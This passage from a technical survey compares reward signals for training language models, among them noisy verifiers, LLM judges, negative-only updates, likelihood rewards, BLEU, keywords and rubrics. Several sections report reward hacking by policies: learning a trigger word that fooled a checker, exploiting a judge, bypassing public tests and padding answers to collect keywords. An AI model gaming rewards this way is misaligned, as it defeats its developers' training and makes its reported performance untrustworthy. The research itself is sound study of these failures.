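Other results in the survey show limits to the theory. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

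The larger limitation is the assumption that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. A policy trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of the tasks, while one trained with the planted error learned to write the word and solved 0.6%. If few outputs contain the word at first, J starts close to 1 and falls only as the policy learns to write it. When the planted error worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

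### Whole-text match as a checker of good answers

The same index also applies to whole-text match as a test of whether an output is good. In the earlier estimate for a 50-token answer, about one good output in 21,000 scored 1, and no bad output did. The false-positive rate is 0 and the false-negative rate is 99.995%, so J is about 0.00005.

This fairly measures how little signal there is, but it is a poor guide to which outputs training will favour. The theory assumes that every good output has the same small chance of a reward. If that were true, E would occasionally earn a 1, F never would, and training would very slowly favour good explanations in general. But A always earns a 1 and E never does, so even though J is positive, nothing in the reward would raise E above F.

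A rule-based mathematics checker doesn't reject answers at random either. If a full stop makes it reject a correct answer, it will do so every time, and a policy can adapt by leaving out the full stop. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their answers in the box a checker looked for, and one that answered in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. A policy can change its format without harming its answer, but it can satisfy whole-text match only by writing A.

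### Models that compare an answer with a reference

Rules work poorly when the answer is a phrase or a short list. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that the answer was a single number for only 60% of the school mathematics problems they collected and 45% of university exam questions in 48 subjects. They instead gave a language model the question, the reference answer and the last step of the output, and asked it whether the answers matched.

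They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 of its verdicts. The rule-based reward gave 1 if the reference text appeared anywhere in the output. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and the table shows the results for one of the three training algorithms they tried:

| Training | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
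| SFT on the reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rule-based reward | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 63.0% | 28.1% |

The judge's advantage grew as the data increased from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. In mathematics, the rule-based run fell from 58.2% to 51.7%, while the run with the small judge rose from 63.4% to 65.0%. On the other subjects, the rule-based run fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the run with the judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The judge also led by about 10 points on two further collections of questions.

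Two features of the experiment probably enlarge these gaps. First, the rule was cruder than the checkers Huang and colleagues tested. It would reward an output that listed several possible answers, so the later decline may come partly from the policy exploiting this. Second, the large judge also graded the final tests, which favors policies trained on its verdicts or a copy of them. But the judge agreed closely with GPT-4o, so I doubt this advantage explains most of the difference.

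Su and colleagues also tried using the judge's probability for its verdict as the reward, instead of 0 or 1. This made little difference in mathematics. On the other subjects, it improved results by up to 4 points with two of the training algorithms. With the third, it made almost no difference for the small judge and lowered the result for the large one by 1.5 points.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested checkers directly, on 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect output each. People had labelled every output. The table shows the share of verdicts that were right:

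| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 44.4% | 41.0% | 37.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% |

The lowest scores for math-verify presumably count answers it could not process as errors, since a checker that rejected everything would be right half the time. Larger language models handled every type of answer well, while the smallest did worse than guessing on three of the four types. Removing the reference answer lowered the score of one of the larger Llama models from 90% to 74%.

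Yan and colleagues then built a harder set from outputs on which strong models disagreed. No model judged more than 73% of them correctly. Always answering "wrong" would have done almost as well, since 71% of the outputs were incorrect.

Some judges of this kind accept outputs with no content, and training can collapse onto such outputs. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to whether it will cause trouble in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, and it recognised more correct answers on their test set. But when they used it in training, the policy learned to exploit it and reached a best average score of 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original judge. They ran the rules first, but this didn't prevent the exploitation, because the judge still decided every case the rules had rejected.

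### When only the rejections are reliable

An exact-match score of 1 is reliable, but a score of 0 may be wrong. With partial tests, a pass is less reliable than a failure. A programming exercise usually comes with a few public examples of inputs and outputs. A program that fails one of them is certainly wrong, but a program that passes them all may still fail on other inputs.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this on the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model before training. The values of J in the last column follow from their figures:

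| Task and check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 0.91 |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 0.89 |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, format and domain checks | 100% | 73.0% | 0.35 |
| OlympiadBench mathematics, model looks for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 0.12 |

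The public tests for TACO catch 88% of wrong programs, yet nearly two-thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. The model solves so few of these problems that the 12% of wrong programs the tests miss outnumber the correct ones. A J of 0.88 would not be a concern if the errors were random, but a program that takes a shortcut past the public tests will pass them every time, and ordinary training makes that shortcut more common.

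Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), never raises the probability of an accepted output directly. It only pushes rejected outputs down. If c of the G outputs in a group pass, the push on the log-probability of each rejected output y is proportional to

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where ρ is a reference model, σ is here the logistic function, and β controls how quickly the push fades. With 4 passes in a group of 16, the first factor is 0.25. The second is 1 while the policy still gives the output the same probability as the reference model, and it shrinks as that probability falls. If every output fails, c is 0 and nothing changes. Xu, He and colleagues chose this because rejections indicate what to avoid but not what to write instead, so pushing is safer when the policy already has some alternatives that pass.

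Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. On CodeContests, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 16 | Within 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

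A user who sees only one answer would be much better off with GRPO, despite its false positives. NOPO preserves a wider range of solutions, which helps if something else can select the right one later. The wider range carried over to other programming problems. After training on CodeContests, NOPO solved an average of 29.5% of problems within 16 attempts on three other sets, compared with 23.3% for GRPO.

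Weak tests don't always do harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on test suites that wrongly accept some programs. The share of reward going to such programs did not grow, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. The mistaken rewards still did some harm, since nearly half of them went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. The effect of weak tests seems to depend on whether the policy can find a shortcut and repeat it.

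NOPO's rule would be wrong for whole-text match, where the zeros are the doubtful scores. To train a model only on the reliable scores, a developer would raise the probability of A without training for or against any other text, which is what supervised fine-tuning aims to do.

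## Scoring long answers by closeness to the chosen one

Exact match gives the paraphrase E and the falsehood F both 0, and supervised fine-tuning scores neither. A developer who wants to give E partial credit using only the text of A must choose a measure of closeness to A. The options include the probability of A, the words an output shares with A, keywords taken from A, and a language model's rating of the output against A. Two more invented outputs help show where each measure fails.

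| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| G | Put a drop of milk in a glass of water and shine a torch through it. The water glows a little blue from the side. Air does the same to sunlight. |
| H | Sunlight has all the rainbow colours mixed together. The air bounces red light around more than blue or yellow, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky. |

G is correct, and a six-year-old could try it with some help, but it is a different kind of answer from A. H is A with one "blue" and one "red" swapped, which makes it false.

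### Replacing a match with a probability

Reasoning models write out some thinking, z, before their answer, y. With exact match, the policy earns a reward only if it happens to write y\* after z. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, remove the element of chance. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes z, the training system inserts the chosen answer after it, and the reward is the probability of that answer:

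$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\big]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

This is the earlier identity for exact match, now applied after the reasoning z. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 0.3 after some piece of reasoning. Exact match would give that reasoning a 1 in 30% of attempts and a 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.21, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that a gradient estimated from one sample never has a higher variance with VeriFree than with exact match. The gradient is

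$$\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets makes reasoning more common if it leads to the chosen answer. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, weighted by how likely that answer already was.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a small language model checked the answers. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on the smaller models, so a developer can do without a checker when answers are short.

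VeriFree replaces the policy's answer with the chosen one, A, and scores the reasoning that came before it, so E and F are not scored directly. A plan such as "sunlight is a mixture, air scatters blue most, use short words" probably makes A more likely than a plan about the sea's reflection does, so training would favour the reasoning behind E over the reasoning behind F. A plan to describe the milk experiment makes A less likely and would get a low reward, even though it leads to G. If the policy writes no reasoning, every attempt at the prompt gets the same reward, and only the weighted fine-tuning term remains.

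### Taking the logarithm

With long answers, VeriFree has the same problem as exact match, because π(y\*|x,z) is still a product with one factor per token. Suppose one plan gives every token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.80, and a better plan gives every token 0.85.

| Reward | Weaker plan | Better plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer (VeriFree) | 0.000014 | 0.00030 | 0.00028 |
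| Average token probability (RLPR) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability | −11.2 | −8.1 | 3.0 |

The better plan makes the answer 21 times as likely, but the difference in the VeriFree reward is too small to move the weights noticeably. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the difference grows with length. Taking the logarithm also changes the gradient:

$$\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\Big]$$

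The second term is now ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without the tiny factor. Zhou and colleagues object that this trains the policy to write the right answer even after bad reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, the update still makes "6" more likely after that reasoning. In VeriFree, a low probability of "6" at that point would make the update small.

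Other likelihood rewards combine the token probabilities differently. *RLPR* (2025) averages them:

$$r(x,z)=\frac1{|y^*|}\sum_t\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

An average tolerates unexpected wording. If the policy gives "bounces" a probability of 0.01 because it would have written "scatters", that factor alone divides the probability of the whole answer by 100, but it lowers the average over 50 tokens by less than 0.02. NOVER, another variant, uses a geometric mean of per-token perplexities. JEPO takes the logarithm after averaging over a group of G attempts:

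$$\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)$$

This is a closer estimate of the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of writing the answer, because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of their average.

Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's average did well at separating answers that humans had labeled good from those labeled bad. Its area under the curve (the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a bad one) was about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. They add that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

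### Likelihood rewards on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards on the same data. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on two sets of short mathematics answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two sets of long texts. The long texts were about 50,000 answers from Alpaca and about 50,000 written proofs. They had no verifier for the long texts, so they measured the perplexity of the reference answers, where lower is better:

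| Data and model | Start | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, Llama | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Proofs, Qwen | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.44 |

The probability reward failed on proofs with both Qwen and Llama, and it made the Llama model worse on Alpaca. The other rewards worked, but none clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, which is much simpler.

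Log-probability rewards may have matched supervised fine-tuning so closely because the two methods had become nearly the same. With the log-probability reward, the Llama model's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could not fully explain this, but before training, longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the reward at first favoured shorter reasoning. On short mathematics answers, the reasoning also shrank but then recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. The reasoning stayed stable when the model was first fine-tuned to write reference answers after its own reasoning, but the final perplexity only equalled that of supervised fine-tuning.

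Thinking may help less with long texts because the model can work out later parts of the answer while writing the earlier ones. It may also take longer to learn. JEPO did eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, with roughly ten times as much training.

Perplexity on the reference is also a narrow measure. Supervised fine-tuning trains for it directly, and a policy that writes excellent answers like G could do badly on it. The experiment shows which rewards can move a model towards the reference texts, but not whether people would like the results.

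For short answers, the choice of reward made less difference. On MATH, the Llama model solved between 42.7% and 44.2% of problems with any of these rewards or with plain exact match when it always wrote its most likely token. With random sampling, however, log-probability training dropped to 34.7%, against 41.4% for exact match. The log-probability reward heavily penalises a policy for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the policy spreads its probability over more answers. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compared a log-likelihood reward with a 0-or-1 reward on identical training data. The log-likelihood version scored 31.49% on mathematics and science, against 31.48% for the 0-or-1 version, and 36.37% against 34.56% on general knowledge.

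### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares the texts themselves. Let pₙ be the share of an output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting each one no more often than it occurs there. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

where c is the length of the output and r that of the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, stops very short outputs from scoring well just by containing a few safe words.

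The next table shows how five outputs score against A. The scores ignore punctuation and capitalization. BLEU is calculated with 1 added to the top and bottom of each fraction, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero.

| Output | Shared words | Shared pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (false near-copy) | 30 of 30 | 25 of 29 | 0.84 |
| E (good paraphrase) | 17 of 33 | 3 of 32 | 0.11 |
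| F (falsehood) | 8 of 30 | 2 of 29 | 0.08 |
| G (good, different) | 8 of 31 | 0 of 30 | 0.06 |
| C (good, short) | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 0.05 |

BLEU ranks E above F, which exact match can't do, but only slightly. Two good answers score below the falsehood, and the false near-copy of A scores far above everything else.

BLEU nevertheless agrees with people surprisingly often. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and had language models of very different strengths write reference answers. They then checked how often each method preferred the same answer as the user:

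| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very weak model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

A second reward model, with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as the smaller one (the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6%). Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so the two seem to make different mistakes. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different. Long references also reduced agreement, which fell to 69.5% with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro that were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared.

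The results in that table depend heavily on the quality of the reference, which limits what they imply for a marked best answer. Answer A came from the policy itself, so it is only as good as the best of four ordinary outputs. It is a weaker reference than an answer from a much stronger model, though better than one from a model with half a billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained on 5,000 prompts, picked from a pool of 50,000 because the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows averages over four tests of open-ended answers:

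| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model, and human evaluators rated the two sets of answers about equally. BLEU can also be up to 48 times faster to compute.

Other groups had worse results with the same idea. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. Some of their questions came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, so the task was close to the sky prompt. GPT-4 rated the untrained model's answers 3.59 out of 5. Training with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in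 the same order, lowered the rating to 3.37. BERTScore can match words with similar meanings, such as "knocks" and "bounces", but training with it also lowered the rating, to 3.49.

The quality of the references probably explains much of this. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the rating to 2.59, so by GPT-4's ratings the reference answers were evidently worse than what the model already wrote. Training a good model to match mediocre answers makes it worse, whatever measure of closeness is used.

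### Keywords and style checks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reward an output for containing the important parts of a reference instead of its exact phrasing. In their method, RLVRR, a language model reads each reference once before training. It lists the key points the answer should cover and picks a few keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program extracts the keywords from the output in the order in which they occur, including repeats. Let K_z^m and K_y^m be the sequences of keywords for point m in the reference and the output. The content reward is

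$$r_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of }K_z^m\text{ and }K_y^m}{\max(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|)}$$

Suppose the keywords for A are "sunlight, rainbow, colours" for one point and "air, bounces, blue, red" for another. For the second point, A contains the sequence air, bounces, blue, red, blue. E contains air, blue, red, blue, which matches four of the five. For the first point, E has only "rainbow", one of the three keywords, so its content reward is (1/3 + 4/5)/2 = 0.57. The other outputs score 0.90 for H, 0.30 for F, 0.27 for G and 0.20 for C. E now has a much clearer lead over F, but the order of the five outputs is the same as with BLEU.

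The style reward comes from short programs that the language model writes for each reference to check things like length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. For A, a program might check that the answer has 25 to 35 words and no bullet points. E, F, G and H would all pass.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with different rewards on 10,000 prompts, with references by GPT-4o-mini. These are averages over five tests of open-ended answers:

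| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR (average token probability) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR was again only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. BLEU was clearly worse, unlike in Chang and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that Jiang and colleagues sampled their prompts at random instead of picking those with low BLEU scores.

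RLVRR beat the learned reward model at both model sizes, but around three-quarters or more of its lead came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. Training with programs that check length and format is good preparation for such tests. On AlpacaEval 2, the lead was about one point.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the keyword formula's safeguards and counted only the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because the policy wrote extremely long answers to collect more keywords. Even the full formula leaves a gap, as H shows, because swapping two keywords removes only one match.

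### Rubrics

A rubric replaces keywords with statements that a language model checks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use 7 to 20 statements per question, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Their reward is

$$R(y)=\frac{w_{\text{ans}}\,j_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i\,j_i}{w_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i}$$

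where each j is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if not, the w's are weights, and j_ans records whether the final answer agrees with the reference. A rubric for the sky prompt could require that the answer gives air's effect on blue light as the cause, and list "says the sea colours the sky" as a pitfall. E and G would do well, while F and H would lose points.

The source of the criteria determines how much freedom the policy has. A developer who bases them on answer A might mark "sunlight contains all the colours" as essential. Chen and colleagues' scheme invalidates any answer that leaves out an essential item, so C would fail even though it is correct and some readers preferred it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extracts the criteria from the instruction instead, so they aren't tied to any one answer.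 Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge can't fix a bad rubric, because it only applies the wrong criteria more accurately.

### A judge with the chosen answer in view

A language model can also score the output by reading it alongside the prompt and the chosen answer, without a fixed list of criteria. A competent model should detect that E gives the same explanation as A and that H contradicts it, which none of the word-based scores can do.

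Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, tested what the reference adds. Their work at Meta also forms part of the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers rule-based checkers can't handle reliably. In different runs, the reward came from scalar reward models, rules, or judges that reason before scoring. The policy's average on five mathematics competitions was 35.2% before training, and afterwards it was:

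| Source of the reward | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.1% | – |
| Rule-based checker | – | 35.7% |
| Judge, 1.7 billion parameters, prompted | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Judge, 32 billion parameters, prompted | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Judge, 32 billion parameters, trained | 43.4% | 43.2% |

The judges in the table did much better than the scalar reward models. Size explains part of this, since the scalar models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but even the smallest judge in the table beat all three of them. Reasoning before scoring did not guarantee success, however. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the policy averaged 35.7%, slightly less than with two of the three scalar models.

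The reference improved the policy trained with the small judge by about two points but made almost no difference with the large judge. This is odd, because the reference made the large judge much more accurate. After training, its verdicts on held-out outputs were right about 92% of the time with the reference and 81% without it. Even without the reference, the large judge may have been accurate enough on most problems for the policy to learn nearly all it could in a run of that length.

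These problems each have one correct answer, so the result may not carry over to explanations for children. For open-ended chat, Whitehouse and colleagues used judges that compared pairs of outputs without a reference. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy won 49.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with a copy of its starting model as the judge, and 47.2% when trained with the better of two scalar reward models.

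Li, Chang and colleagues come closer to testing a scorer with a reference on long answers. Besides word overlap, they tried PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters that they had trained on 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an output and a quality rating from 1 to 5. Using PrefBERT as the reward raised GPT-4's average rating of the policy's answers from 3.59 to 3.98, whereas ROUGE-L and BERTScore had made the policy worse with the same references. Evidently, a learned scorer can provide a useful reward from a mediocre reference even when word overlap can't.

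A reward model with 3 billion parameters that used no reference reached 3.99, although people found its policy's answers too wordy. The main benefit of the reference may therefore have been that the scorer could be 20 times smaller. PrefBERT's input also leaves out the prompt, so it can check whether G resembles A but not whether G answers the question about the sky.

### Good answers of another kind

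All these methods reward closeness to A, but they differ in which changes lower the reward and how quickly. With BLEU, the reward falls off within a few changed words. With RLVRR, the wording can change if the keywords stay the same, and with a good judge, any wording of the same explanation can score well. G is far from A by all of these standards. A judge may still give it a high score, but only by ignoring the reference and relying on its own knowledge, as a judge without a reference does.

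Training can make this worse over time, because a policy that gets closer to its references gives less probability to everything else. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that RLPR overfits to the reference answers in this way. They keep RLPR's average token probability, written r(·), and add a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference:

$$\bar r=\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\Delta\le r(y^*)/\gamma\big],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0\big)$$

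Here y is the answer the policy wrote, and α + β = 1. In the main runs, β was 0.01 and γ was 10. If the reasoning gives A an average token probability of 0.60, the policy earns the bonus for an answer with an average token probability between 0.54 and 0.60. The idea is that when the policy assigns its own answer nearly as high a probability as the reference, the two answers probably agree.

On a test of open-ended writing, a Llama model scored 71.6 with the bonus and 53.5 with plain RLPR, and a Qwen model scored 70.9 and 67.5. The training questions weren't writing tasks, so the gains transferred from other kinds of questions. Raising β to 0.1 removed most of the Qwen model's gain. Huang, Lin and colleagues also had a language model reword the reference answers, and the policy trained with the bonus gave the reworded answers a higher probability than the RLPR policy did.

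That is evidence that the bonus helps with paraphrases like E. It helps less with G. The bonus depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to two texts, so a fluent but false answer like F could receive it as easily as a good answer.

### Several references

The obvious remedy is to store more than one good answer. If the developer keeps both A and G, outputs close to either can score well. The methods combine references in different ways. BLEU allows each word sequence as often as it occurs in any one reference, and RLVRR takes the best-matching reference for each key point. For VeriFree, the natural extension is to add up the probabilities, which gives the policy's chance of writing any of the references:

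$$r(x,z)=\sum_k\pi_\theta(y^{(k)}\mid x,z)$$

Using several references does little for long answers. Five equally likely 50-token references raise the chance of a match from one in 70,000 to one in 14,000. With log-probabilities, it matters whether we take the logarithms before or after combining the references. Averaging the logarithms would penalise a plan for the milk experiment because it makes A unlikely, while the logarithm of the summed probabilities would depend almost entirely on G.

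Adding references can also raise the scores of bad answers. When G is added as a second reference for BLEU, the number of words F shares with the references rises from 8 to 12, because G contains "a", "and" and "to".

Three experiments tested extra references, and all found small gains. Chang and colleagues compared scores with users' choices and found 74.2% agreement with five references, about two points more than with one good reference. Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt for RLVRR, and using only one lowered the smaller model's average just slightly, from 31.1 to 30.7. Zhou and colleagues collected different correct ways of writing the answers to 12,000 mathematics problems, and adding them to VeriFree improved results slightly.

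None of these experiments used references chosen to differ in kind. The mathematics answers were equivalent by design, and language models often write similar answers to the same prompt. Five versions of A would help G very little, so the small gains don't show how much a deliberately varied set could add.

Such a set is also hard to build when each prompt has only one pick. Of the 1,000 imaginary readers of the sky answers, 250 chose C and 125 chose B, so their picks would give the developer three references and a weight for each. With one reader per prompt, the developer has only A as a reference.
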